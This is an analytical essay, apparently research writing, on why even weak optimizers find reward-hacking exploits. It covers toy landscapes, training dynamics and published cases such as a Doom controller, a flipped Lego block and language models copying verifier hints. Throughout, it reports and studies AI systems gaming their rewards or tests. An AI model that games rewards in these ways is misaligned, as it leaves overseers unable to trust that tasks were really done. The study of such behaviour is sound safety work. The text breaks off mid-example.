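# Exploit density and basins of attraction: why weak optimizers find exploits

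## The argument that flawed environments, more than strong optimizers, produce exploits

Reward hacking, or specification gaming, occurs when an AI system earns a high score on a task without doing what the task's designers wanted. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues had collected around 60 examples when they published *Specification gaming* in 2020. Large language models behave this way, but so do search methods with about a thousand adjustable numbers and no general knowledge of the world, which suggests that finding a loophole may not take ingenuity. One explanation is that exploits come mainly from the environment, where loopholes are so common and so easy to reach that almost any search will find one.

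In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained neural networks to imitate a level of the video game Doom in which monsters shoot fireballs at the player from across a room. They then trained a controller inside the imitation and scored it by how long it survived. The controller was tiny, a linear function with 1,088 parameters (adjustable numbers), though it had the unusual advantage of being able to read the internal state of the network that generated the game. In their initial experiments, it found a way of moving that, in some runs, kept the monsters from firing at all. The same movement put out fireballs that had begun to form. Moving this way has no such effect in the real game.

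### Terms

An *optimizer* is any procedure that searches for behaviour with a higher score. Examples include evolution, gradient descent and reinforcement learning. Gradient descent repeatedly nudges a network's parameters in the direction that improves the score, and reinforcement learning makes actions more likely when reward follows them. The *environment* is everything the optimizer trains in or gets its score from, including the simulator, the rules, the tests and the reward. The *proxy reward* is the score the computer calculates as a stand-in for what the designer wants. The Doom controller's proxy reward was the number of time steps it survived in the imitation, but its designers wanted it to survive in Doom itself.

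A *flaw* is a defect in the environment that lets a behaviour score well without doing the intended task, and an *exploit* is a behaviour that scores well by using a flaw. In the imitation game, the flaw was that monsters could fail to fire, and the exploit was a particular way of moving that kept them from firing. An *intended solution* scores well by doing what the designer wanted, which here would be dodging.

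In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes from machine learning, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) separate faulty rewards from faulty simulators because the former usually need a new reward and the latter a bug fix or an added constraint. They call the boundary fuzzy, since the reward and the constraints jointly specify the task. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that every instance of exploiting an inaccurate learned model, as the Doom controller did, reduces to an instance of reward hacking, though the reverse may not hold. Here, "flaw" covers both kinds of defect.

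*Optimizer strength* is how much of the space of behaviours a search can effectively cover, given its size, number of tries, training time and prior knowledge. An *exhaustive search* is the strongest possible because it scores every candidate and keeps the best, but most real tasks have far too many candidates for that. A *local search* scores only small variations on its current behaviour and moves to one that scores better, so its result depends on where it started and what lies nearby.

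A *reward slope* is a series of small changes in behaviour, each of which scores a little better than the last. A *basin of attraction* is the set of starting points from which a given optimizer ends at the same solution. The term comes from river basins, where rain falling anywhere in the basin drains into the same river, although if reward is pictured as height, the optimizer moves uphill.

### A landscape of 100 positions

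In a simple example, 100 positions in a row each represent a behaviour, and the height of a position is the proxy reward for that behaviour. Three peaks of height 6 are exploits. Reward rises towards each of them by half a point per step over twelve steps on either side, so each exploit has a basin of 25 positions, including the summit. The intended solution is a higher peak, at 10, but reward rises towards it by two points per step over only five steps on either side, so its basin has 11 positions. The other 14 positions are flat, with a reward of zero.

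A hill-climber, the simplest kind of local search, is a weak optimizer. It starts at a random position and keeps moving to a higher neighbour until neither of its two neighbours is higher. In this landscape, it ends on an exploit from 75 of the 100 possible starts, reaches the intended solution from 11, and never moves from the other 14. An exhaustive search, which is a strong optimizer, compares all 100 heights and picks the intended solution every time.

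Swapping the heights, so that the exploits stand at 10 and the intended solution at 6, doesn't affect how often the hill-climber ends on an exploit. The basins are as wide as before, so it still does so three times in four. The exhaustive search, however, now picks an exploit every time. The strong optimizer also finds more exploits than the weak one if the original heights are kept but one of the flat positions becomes an exploit of height 20, with flat ground on both sides. The exhaustive search always finds this exploit, while the hill-climber finds it only if it starts on it or directly beside it, which is the case for three of the 100 positions.

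| Landscape | Hill-climber ends on an exploit | Exhaustive search picks |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits at 6, intended solution at 10 | 75% | the intended solution |
| Exploits at 10, intended solution at 6 | 75% | an exploit |
| Exploits at 6, intended solution at 10, one isolated exploit at 20 | 78% | the isolated exploit |

Most optimizers lie between these extremes. Giving the hill-climber several random starts and keeping the best result makes it stronger. In the original landscape, two starts raise the chance of ending on an exploit slightly, to 77%, because some runs that would have stayed on flat ground reach an exploit from the second start. Ten starts lower it to 31%, because at least one has probably landed in the narrow basin of the intended solution. With the heights swapped, two starts raise the chance to 94% and five raise it to 99.9%. A stronger optimizer can therefore end on exploits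 more or less often, depending on which peaks are higher, and even within one landscape the trend can reverse as strength increases.

The example also shows the difference between exploit density and basin width. *Exploit density* is the share of candidate behaviours that are exploits, under a stated way of sampling the candidates. If only the summits count as exploits and every position is equally likely, the density in the original landscape is 3%. The hill-climber's 75% comes from the width of the basins. A landscape with low exploit density can therefore still be unsafe if slopes surround the exploits, and a somewhat higher density might do little harm if no slopes led to them.

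*Hardening* means changing an environment to remove flaws or put them out of reach. Flattening one exploit peak and its slopes lowers the hill-climber's exploit rate from 75% to 50%. Flattening all three lowers the rate to zero, but removing the exploits does not by itself make the task easier to learn. The hill-climber still finds the intended solution from only 11 starts and now gets stuck from 89.

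All of these results follow from widths and heights chosen to produce them. The example proves that a weak optimizer can exploit more often than a strong one, but it isn't evidence that real environments have this shape. The argument needs premises about real environments.

### The premises

The argument that flawed environments, more than strong optimizers, produce exploits runs as follows:

1. Environments have many flaws.
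2. Many different behaviours can use each flaw.
3. On the way to many of those behaviours the proxy reward rises, so that wide basins surround them.
4. A local search follows rising reward, whatever makes it rise.
5. So even a local search will often arrive at an exploit.

People who build environments commonly believe that these environments have many flaws. Dharna and colleagues report that experienced developers have learned to expect exploitable loopholes in most reward functions. Krakovna and colleagues explain that a specification rests on unwritten assumptions, often about details the designer never considered, and that more complex tasks involve more assumptions that could be wrong. When the proxy reward comes from a learned model, there may be even more errors. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, gives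 as its best guess that an adversary with moderate resources could exploit every machine-learning system then in use on a non-trivial task.

One flaw can support many exploits. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm whose task was to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm collected it by flipping the block over. Many motions leave a block upside down, but stacking needs a grasp, a lift, an alignment and a release, in that order, and an error in any of them spoils the result. This example may not generalise to every flaw, because some may be exploitable only through one exact sequence of actions, like the isolated spike in the toy landscape.

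The argument depends mostly on the claim about slopes, and the published support for that claim is indirect. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of cases from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) write that exploiting a loophole in the score is often functionally simpler than achieving the desired outcome. They also describe fitness measures, the scores that guide evolution, as funnels that direct the search. These remarks come close to the premise, but a simple exploit may have no slope leading to it. For example, half of a one-line program that exits early and reports success may score nothing. To conclude from the simplicity of exploits that local search finds them, one must also assume either that the intermediate steps raise the score or that the behaviour is simple enough to turn up by chance.

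Learned classifiers provide more direct evidence of slopes. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini describes the standard attack. The attacker takes an image that a model classifies correctly and runs ordinary gradient descent on the pixels instead of on the model's parameters. If the model's confidence in the right answer is plotted as a surface, it slopes down along a path that is relatively easy to find, and the altered image at the bottom is very close to the original. The attack needs no clever search, but it does require access to gradients, so it shows that a slope exists but not that every local search could follow it.

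Reinforcement learning on language models has a kind of slope that the toy landscape leaves out. Training adjusts the probability of each answer, so the model's "position" is a distribution of behaviours. Suppose that an exploit is all or nothing, and that the model already produces it once in every several hundred attempts, which is the exploit's *starting rate*. Those rare attempts score above the others, so training makes them slightly more frequent in the next batch. Average reward therefore rises smoothly with the probability of the exploit, even though a half-finished version earns nothing. If the starting rate is effectively zero, training has no successful attempts to reinforce.

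The least disputed premise is that a search follows reward regardless of its source. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which studies language models on software tasks, says that training strengthens any behaviour that satisfies the reward while violating its intent, just as it would strengthen a real solution. Dharna and colleagues make the same point about simulators, where a reinforcement-learning algorithm does not distinguish between playing the game and using an artifact of the software around it. The US standards institute NIST describes reward hacking as models "converging on unintended solutions" that provide high reward, which fits the picture of basins well.

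### A weak conclusion and a strong one

One could draw a weak conclusion or a much stronger one from these premises. The weak conclusion is that finding exploits does not require a strong optimizer. The stronger one is that the environment's flaws matter more than the optimizer's strength, so someone predicting how much exploitation will occur would learn more from studying the environment than the optimizer.

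The weak conclusion needs only some clear cases, and the Doom controller is a reasonable one. The FAR.AI essay comes close to stating the conclusion in general terms. It considers a main AI system that trains against the judgments of a helper system, and notes that the adversary who finds the helper's errors might in practice be "a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD", the common form of gradient descent. The essay also cites its authors' own attack on KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in which an opponent trained with less than 14% of the computing power used for KataGo won 97% of its games. That is still a lot of computing power, so the result is better evidence that an attacker can be weak relative to its target than that it can be weak in absolute terms.

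The strong conclusion is a reconstruction, and none of these authors defends it. In FAR.AI's essay, the likelihood of an exploit depends on the main system's ability and information as well as its incentive, so strength has a role of its own. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the behaviours they collected to misspecification of the task "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm". But even if the fault lies in the task, it might appear only under a powerful search, and they say something very similar elsewhere in their post.

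The claim that flawed environments matter more than strong optimizers is trivially true in one sense, because an environment without flaws has by definition no exploits, however strong the optimizer. The more interesting claim is that, among the environments and optimizers people actually use, moving from a badly flawed environment to a fairly clean one changes the exploit rate more than moving from a weak optimizer to a strong one. The toy landscape can't be used to test this, because in its original form, flattening the exploit peaks and replacing the hill-climber with an exhaustive search each reduce the exploit rate from 75% to zero. Testing it would require measurements that vary the environment and the optimizer separately.

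### Three rival explanations

Existing results often fit several explanations. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests language-model agents on tasks with tools, reports that hardening its environments cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success stayed at about 83%. Tighter boundaries around the evaluation contributed most, followed by reduced access to files. This result is consistent with the strong conclusion, but also with the view that careless construction is to blame. The paper also reports that the same models rarely used exploits on tasks of one or two steps but did so much more often at five, which suggests that the difficulty of the intended task matters too. The explanations differ more clearly in their predictions of what happens when only one thing changes.

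#### Strength decides

On this view, some flaw is nearly always present, but not every search can reach it. Krakovna and colleagues write that with even a slight misspecification, a very good algorithm might find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm would miss it and stay closer to what the designer had in mind. The isolated spike in the toy landscape works the same way. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a related mechanism. Early in training, a high proxy reward goes along with real quality. Strong optimization then pushes the model towards unusual outputs that were scarce in the data behind the evaluator, where superficial signs of quality come to dominate the score.

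Experiments in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) fit this well. Larger models earned more proxy reward but less true reward, the measure of what the designers wanted. Longer training raised both at first, then lowered the true reward. When agents could choose their actions more precisely, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell. Some of the declines were sudden, described in the paper as phase transitions.

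If optimizer strength determines whether exploits are found, exploit rates in a fixed environment should rise with model size, training time and number of tries, and should be close to zero below some level of strength. Cases like the Doom controller should be exceptions, partly explained by special access. The forum post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* makes a similar prediction, that larger-scale reinforcement learning will make the problem worse. The flawed-environment argument also allows the opposite outcome, where a stronger optimizer abandons a broad exploit because it has found a higher intended peak. Frequent results of that kind would be strong evidence against the strength view.

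Comparisons between existing models are weaker evidence than they may look. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of evaluation failures, cites a benchmark on which the language model DeepSeek-V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases and its relative R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The review treats the gap as suggestive about this kind of training in one model family, but does not infer a general effect of scale from differences between models, because they also differ in training, prompting and architecture. The gap is also not clearly an effect of optimizer strength. Reinforcement learning might make a model better at searching, but it might also have rewarded exploits directly, in which case flaws in the earlier training environments are part of the cause.

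#### Only badly built environments behave this way

Someone who holds this view can deny the argument's opening premise and still accept every later step. Many flaws, wide basins and easy exploits would then result from hurried engineering, not from the nature of environments in general. *Coding or Cheating?* investigates a leak that fits this view. Builders of coding environments restore a real software project to its state before a bug was fixed, then ask the model to fix the bug. If they prepare the project incorrectly, it still contains its later history, from which the model can recover the fix, but correct preparation removes the leak. Lehman and colleagues also report that repairs often worked. For instance, their cases of automated program repair all ended in properly debugged programs once the researchers had changed the score or disallowed certain behaviours.

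If exploits come more from flawed environments than from strong optimizers, exploit rates should fall towards zero as builders take more care, and stay there for weak and strong optimizers alike. Each repair should leave fewer exploits, until after a reasonable number of repairs none worth worrying about remain. If new exploits keep appearing at much the same rate after each repair, that is evidence against this view.

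Several people with experience of the problem doubt that careful design is enough to prevent exploits. Dharna and colleagues anticipate the objection that the designer is to blame, and reply that a new objective should remain untrusted even after extensive experimentation. Epoch AI, a research group, interviewed people who build training environments for language models and heard that preventing exploits takes extensive iteration on both environments and tasks. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, a 2026 forum post, goes further, arguing that it is surprisingly easy for a careful builder to make an environment that a model can pass only by exploiting it. Its example is FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians had reviewed. These are informed opinions, not measurements, but they make it hard to define "badly built" in a way that excludes most environments in use.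 If the phrase covers nearly all of them, the rival view is no different from the argument it opposes.

An environment can be safer without having fewer flaws if the flaws are harder to reach. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a word game with a solution file hidden in the file system at six levels of concealment. The average exploit rate across the five models tested fell with each increase in concealment, and two of the models went from 100% to zero as soon as the file was no longer trivially accessible. Counting flaws would have missed this effect, because the flaw was present at every level. The result favours a version of the flawed-environment argument in which the slopes leading to exploits and the starting exploit rates matter more than the number of flaws.

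#### What matters is whether the intended task still offers reward

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) states this view outright. The company, which sells model-training services, calls reward hacking "a dynamics problem" and presents its account as complementary to the usual one about faulty specifications. Its researchers trained a language model with one billion parameters on short writing tasks. They mixed a visible reward, for following the instructions, with a hidden reward for including an arbitrary word that the instructions never mentioned:

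combined reward = (1 − *w*) × visible reward + *w* × hidden reward

Here *w* is the weight of the hidden part. Suppose *w* is 0.1 and a batch contains two answers. One includes the secret word and scores 0.7 on the instructions, and the other omits the word and scores 0.9. Their combined rewards are 0.73 and 0.81, so training favours the answer that follows the instructions better. If the model has mastered the instructions and both answers score 1.0 on them, the combined rewards are 1.0 with the word and 0.9 without it, so training favours the exploit. Training also favours the exploit when the task is impossible and both answers score zero on the instructions, because only the secret word earns any reward.

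Prime Intellect lists three conditions for an exploit to take over. A batch must include attempts with and without the exploit, the exploit's starting rate must be above zero, and the pull of the visible reward must not dominate. Exploits should therefore spread fastest on tasks that are too easy or too hard, and slowest on moderately difficult tasks where the model is still improving. By the same reasoning, adding a rule to block an exploit can speed its spread if the rule also makes it harder to score on the intended task.

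This can happen without any change to the flaw or the optimizer, which makes it the most direct challenge to the strong conclusion. Prime Intellect stresses that the same reward function, with the same gap between proxy and intent, can produce very different behaviour. But in its comparison of task difficulties, the secret word reached half of its possible reward within 100 training steps in every version, so the reward still available on the intended task delayed the exploit without preventing it. The experiment leaves the weak conclusion intact, given how small the model was.

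If this view is right, training models on difficult tasks risks reinforcing exploits. *We need to RL less*, a forum post, repeats the claim that the most useful training tasks are ones a model fails almost every time, where it would probably fail a single attempt but succeed at least once in 64. The model rarely earns reward in the intended way on such tasks, so an exploit it finds even modestly often at the start of training could be the more frequent source of reward.

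## What the mathematics of search says about density, slopes and basins

When a model almost always fails a task, the outcome of training depends on how often the model happens to find an exploit and how quickly training makes whatever it finds more frequent. Simple mathematical models describe both. They also show that "density", "slope" and "basin" mean little unless one specifies the optimizer.

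### Blind search

A blind search samples behaviours at random and learns nothing from earlier tries. If a share *d* of the candidates are exploits, each try misses with probability 1 − *d*, and *n* independent tries all miss with probability (1 − *d*)ⁿ. So:

chance of finding at least one exploit = 1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ

At a density of 1%, this chance passes one half on the 69th try. At 0.01%, it takes about 6,930 tries. A density a hundred times lower takes about a hundred times as many tries because, for small *d*, the result depends almost entirely on the product of the density *d* and the number of tries *n*. In blind search, density therefore matters more than effort only if it varies more in practice. If the environments people use differ ten-thousandfold in density while the number of tries differs tenfold, the environment will explain most of the variation in who finds exploits, and if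 those ranges are reversed, effort will explain most of it.

Finding an exploit is also different from ending on one. Suppose the search stops at the first behaviour that scores well, and a share *g* of the candidates are intended solutions. The probability that this first success is an exploit is *d*/(*d* + *g*), however many tries it takes. With exploits at 0.01% and intended solutions at 0.001%, the first success is an exploit ten times out of eleven. Here the strong conclusion holds exactly, because extra effort makes success more likely without changing the chance that it is an exploit. But a search that continues after its first success and keeps its best result will end on whichever peak is higher, as the exhaustive search did in the landscape of 100 positions.

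The density *d* also depends on both the environment and the model. A language model does not sample uniformly from all possible strings, and its training has already made some behaviours far more common than others. An exploit's starting rate is its density under the model's sampling distribution. Prior knowledge, which is part of optimizer strength, therefore changes *d* and *g* before the search begins, and could raise either more than the other.

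### How reinforcement multiplies a rare exploit

The simplest description of how reinforcement learning spreads a successful behaviour comes from evolutionary biology. In the *replicator equation*, a type spreads in proportion to how far its fitness exceeds the population average. Let *p* be the share of attempts that are exploits, and let an exploit earn Δ more reward than the alternative. Then:

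rate of change of *p* = Δ × *p* × (1 − *p*)

The odds of an exploit, *p*/(1 − *p*), grow as e^(Δ*t*), where *t* is training time. An exploit with a starting rate of *p*₀ makes up half of all attempts when *t* = ln((1 − *p*₀)/*p*₀)/Δ.

*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) gives a discrete-step version, which multiplies each behaviour's probability by e raised to its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If Δ is 1, the odds of an exploit are multiplied by 2.7 at each step. An exploit that starts at a rate of 0.16% (odds of 1 to 624) reaches 39% after six steps and 64% after seven.

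An exploit with reward advantage Δ takes 6.4/Δ to reach 50% if it starts at 0.16%, and 2.5/Δ if it starts at 7.8%. Experiments with planted exploits, described later, measured starting rates about this far apart. The second exploit is 49 times as common at the start but reaches 50% only 2.6 times as fast, because the time depends on the logarithm of the starting odds. The reward advantage has a much larger effect. Halving it doubles the time, which delays the rarer exploit as much as cutting its starting odds from 1:624 to 1:389,376.

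Δ can also change during training. In Prime Intellect's secret-word example, Δ was −0.08 while the model was still learning the instructions and 0.1 afterwards, so under the same equation the exploit first becomes rarer and then spreads.

These results apply to *natural gradient* ascent, the kind of update that matches the replicator equation. It measures the size of a step by how much the model's behaviour changes. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the equations for several methods of training language models. Ordinary gradient ascent measures a step by how much the parameters change, and is far slower to pick up rare behaviours. With two options, the growth rate becomes Δ × *p*² × (1 − *p*)², so a behaviour that is ten times rarer starts off growing about a hundred times more slowly. GRPO, a widely used method, samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts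 the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight, and for rewards of 1 and 0 it lowers the exponents from 2 to 3/2.

Solving these equations for Δ = 1 gives the times below. The units differ between rows, so only the last column allows a comparison.

| Search method | Starting rate 0.16% | Starting rate 7.8% | How many times longer the rarer exploit takes |
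|---|---|---|---|
| Blind search (tries for an even chance of one exploit) | 433 | 9 | 48 |
| Ordinary gradient ascent (time to reach half) | 637 | 17 | 38 |
| GRPO (time to reach half) | 50 | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| Replicator equation (time to reach half) | 6.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

Density therefore has a nearly proportional effect on blind search and ordinary gradient ascent, but a much smaller effect on methods that amplify rare successes.

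All the equations describe averages over infinitely many samples, but real training draws a few answers at a time. An exploit with a 7.8% chance of appearing in each answer shows up in 48% of groups of eight, while one with a 0.16% chance shows up in only 1.3%. Groups without the exploit provide no information about its reward. Rad and colleagues compare the resulting randomness to genetic drift and show that it shrinks with the square root of the group size.

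Reinforcement learning can select among behaviours a real model already has, at least when researchers build the model to work that way. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) taught a one-billion-parameter model to answer multiple-choice questions either "as Alice" or "as Bob", about half the time each. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. After reinforcement learning on A-questions only, the model almost always responded as Alice. Its accuracy on B-questions, which were identical apart from the label, fell from 40% to zero because Alice refused them, although the model could still do the task.

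### Where the boundary between basins lies

If an exploit and an intended solution earn exactly the same reward, neither has an advantage Δ over the other. The replicator equation then keeps their relative shares constant, but ordinary gradient ascent changes them, which creates basins.

Consider a model that can give three responses: a correct one, an exploit and one that the reward rejects. The first two score 1 and the third scores 0. A *softmax policy* gives each response a score, called a logit, and makes its probability proportional to e raised to that logit. Write *c*, *h* and *r* for the probabilities of the correct, exploiting and rejected responses. The average reward is *c* + *h*, and its slope with respect to each logit is:

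- correct: *c* × *r*
- exploit: *h* × *r*
- rejected: −(*c* + *h*) × *r*

Gradient ascent moves each logit in proportion to its slope, so the gap between the exploit's logit and the correct response's logit changes at the rate *r* × (*h* − *c*). That gap equals ln(*h*/*c*), so the exploit becomes more common relative to the correct response when *h* > *c* and less common when *h* < *c*. The boundary between the basins is therefore *h* = *c*. The rejected responses affect how fast the gap changes but not the direction.

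Suppose training starts with 20% correct responses, 30% exploits and 50% rejected responses. At first, correct responses and exploits both become more common as rejected responses become rarer. Correct responses peak at about 28%, when 85% of all responses are accepted, then fall to 17% when 99% are accepted and 7% when 99.9% are. If the starting shares of correct responses and exploits are swapped, exploits rise from 20% to 28% and then decline, so early growth in exploits is a poor predictor of whether they will eventually dominate.

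From the same start, the replicator equation multiplies both kinds of success by the same factor and ends with 40% correct responses and 60% exploits. The basin arises because ordinary gradient ascent reinforces common successes disproportionately. The environment alone cannot account for it, since both calculations use the same rewards and starting shares.

Barzdukas and colleagues prove a more general version. If any number of behaviours tie for the highest reward and some other behaviour earns less, ordinary gradient ascent on a softmax keeps raising the ratio of a more common tied behaviour to a less common one. Rad and colleagues find the same pattern for GRPO, where the accepted answer with the highest starting probability eventually displaces all the others.

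This complicates the argument from density. If one correct response has a starting rate of 20% and thirty distinct exploits have starting rates of 1% each, exploits are more common in total, but the search settles on the correct response because it is the most common single behaviour. Having many exploits helps a local search reach *some* exploit only if reinforcing one also makes the others more likely. That doesn't happen in a softmax with separate logits, but related behaviours in a neural network share parameters, so thirty variants of one trick might become more likely together and act as a single behaviour with a starting rate of 30%.

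### When reward rises while correctness falls

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model against an automatic check, or verifier, such as a set of program tests. In Rad and colleagues' equations for RLVR, the long-run result depends on the share of correct answers that pass minus the share of wrong answers that pass. If the difference is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear, and verifier errors only slow this down. If it is negative, wrong answers take over. In experiments on Python tasks with artificial verifier errors, accuracy switched from rising to falling at the predicted point.

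This result assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) emphasises that a weak test suite instead accepts the same wrong program every time. Suppose a verifier passes 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If both pass at random, correct answers earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones earn 0.2. But if the 20% consists of one wrong program that always passes, that program earns 1, while correct answers still average 0.9. An exploit can therefore have the highest reward even when the verifier is right most of the time.

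Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse persistent errors of this kind. They assume that the verifier gives only 0 or 1, never changes and accepts every correct response. They also assume exact gradient ascent in continuous time, which rules out sampling noise, large steps and the modified updates of practical training methods. Let *P* be the share of responses that the verifier accepts and *q* the share of accepted responses that are exploits. Correctness is then *P* × (1 − *q*), and it changes at the rate:

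(1 − *q*) × (growth of *P*) − *P* × (growth of *q*)

The first term is the correctness gained because more responses pass, and the second is the correctness lost because more of the passing responses are exploits. Moya and colleagues prove that reward rises while correctness falls over some stretch of training if and only if the loss exceeds the gain at some moment.

The three-response example shows both regimes. At the start, with *P* at 50% and *q* at 60%, the gain is 0.038 per unit of time and the loss is 0.006, so correctness improves even though the exploit share is growing. By the time 99% of responses pass, few rejected responses remain to convert, and the loss is about thirty times the gain, so correctness falls.

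Their second result explains when the exploit share grows. For each group of responses, let *s* be the gradient of the logarithm of the group's probability, which is the direction in parameter space that makes the group more likely fastest. The exploit share grows if and only if:

(*s*exploit − *s*correct) · (*s*correct − *s*rejected) + *q* × |*s*exploit − *s*correct|² > 0

The second term is never negative and grows with the share of exploits, because the model learns from its own samples. The first term, which the paper calls leakage, depends on the model's internal structure. Leakage is positive when learning to give correct rather than rejected responses also pushes the model from correct responses towards exploits. In the softmax with three separate logits, leakage is −1 and the second term is 2*q*, so the condition reduces to *q* > 1/2, the boundary derived above. With shared parameters,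 leakage can take other values, so the boundary can lie almost anywhere.

Their experiments on a simple artificial choice task, with a softmax policy over fixed features, show such a shift. When exploits started at 10% of accepted responses, reward and correctness both improved. When they started at 50%, correctness declined throughout. When they started at 30%, correctness improved for a while and then fell, and the exploit share grew even though it had started well below half.

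They also trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending but the wrong beginning, so copying the hint passed. Fine-tuning first brought the model to 30% correct responses, 30% exploits and 40% rejected responses. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4% of its responses to test prompts passed, but only 2.2% were correct. A model with three separate logits would have started exactly on the boundary. The language model may have shifted towards copying because copying is the same operation on every prompt, so training on one prompt helps on all of them, though the experiment does not isolate that cause.

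Moya and colleagues prove that a run in which every response the verifier accepts is correct and a run in which some are exploits can produce identical training records. The verifier's rewards are therefore not enough to tell such runs apart, which requires outside information about correctness. When the researchers checked a random quarter of the accepted responses and used the results to correct the updates, correctness on test prompts reached 95.2%.

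Zhang got a very different result after using GRPO to train three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters for 400 steps on 250 programming tasks. The rewards came from test suites whose gaps were natural rather than planted. The share of wrong programs that passed was at its long-run level within the first few steps, then stayed flat in two models and declined in the third. Doubling the length of training did not increase it. The models had already made the same errors before training.

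The theory predicts a flat or falling share if exploits start out less common than correct answers, or if training is too short for the gap to widen much. The wrong programs also varied, and all 55 in the largest category of error were different. Exploits spread this thinly resemble the thirty 1% exploits above, none of which is common enough to win. Zhang limits the conclusion to small models and short training, but the result shows that a local search does not always move towards a persistent flaw, even when the flaw's starting rate is above zero.

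### How designers create slopes

In the three-response model, the reward is all or nothing, and the only slope is in the probabilities. Designers often add slopes to the reward itself. If a robot is rewarded only for reaching its goal, an untrained robot may never get there, and the reward is flat everywhere around its starting point. *Reward shaping* adds smaller rewards for progress, which widens the intended solution's basin but can also create new peaks.

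*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on reward shaping, gives a small example. A bicycle moves along four positions in a row, with the goal beyond the last. Each move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A forward move now earns 2 points and a backward move still loses 1, so riding one step forward and one step back earns 1. If future rewards count in full, repeating this forever earns more than any finite prize, so the best behaviour is to keep doing it and never reach the goal.

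Most reinforcement learning discounts future rewards by a factor γ for each step of delay. In this example, with γ at 0.99, shuttling forever from the first position is worth about 51 and riding straight to the goal about 103. With γ at 0.999, shuttling is worth about 501 and the direct route about 106. The choice of γ, a setting of the optimizer, therefore determines which peak is higher. Even at 0.99, a learner that hasn't yet reached the goal earns a positive reward for shuttling, so it may settle into that behavior.

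Klassen quotes a 1998 case in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle by rewarding it for driving towards a goal, with no penalty for driving away. It rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. The boat in the racing game CoastRunners, discussed two sections later, also went in circles for reward.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that cannot create such loops. The designer gives every state a number, its *potential* Φ, and adds the following reward to each move:

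γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

In the bicycle example with no discounting, Klassen assigns the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal 9 as well. A forward move between positions earns a bonus of 3, as before, but a backward move now loses 3. One step forward and one back reduces the total reward by 2, exactly as it did without shaping. The total bonus is 9 on every route from the first position to the goal, because the gains and losses along any loop cancel. With discounting, the bonus likewise shifts the value of every policy (a rule for choosing actions) from a given starting state by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

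Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added reward without the potential-based form may make a worse policy optimal if the designer knows nothing about how the environment responds to actions. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) also states the guarantee for arbitrary dynamics. But a bonus without this form can be harmless in a particular environment, such as one where moving backwards is impossible.

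The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the ranking of policies, but it doesn't determine where a limited search will stop. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several common algorithms, a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner that starts with different estimates of how good each action is. In terms of basins, this shaping changes the starting point without changing the heights of the peaks. That can help a weak search find the intended solution, but a badly chosen potential could start it in the wrong basin. If the original reward is flawed, the shaping preserves the flaw.

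In robotics, shaping often follows a reference movement that engineers have computed from a simpler model. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* warns that the choice and weighting of these references is critical, since a policy can overfit to them instead of learning the intended task. This is probably the clearest support for the premise that slopes lead to exploits. Designers add slopes because they expect a local search to climb them, so any mistake in a slope's direction affects the searches that most need the slope.

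### What the existence theorems prove

Two theoretical papers prove that almost any imperfect proxy reward or simulator can mislead an optimizer. But the existence of exploits is not enough to settle the argument in favour of blaming the environment.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward and a true reward *hackable* if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward. In its example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room adds 1 to the true reward. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy from 0 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 2 to 1. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair is not hackable, because any switch that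 raises the proxy adds at least 1 to the true reward from those two rooms and loses at most 1 from the kitchen.

That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen, while another cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and cleans nothing else. Switching from the first to the second raises the proxy from 0.5 to 0.6 but lowers the true reward from 1.5 to 0.6.

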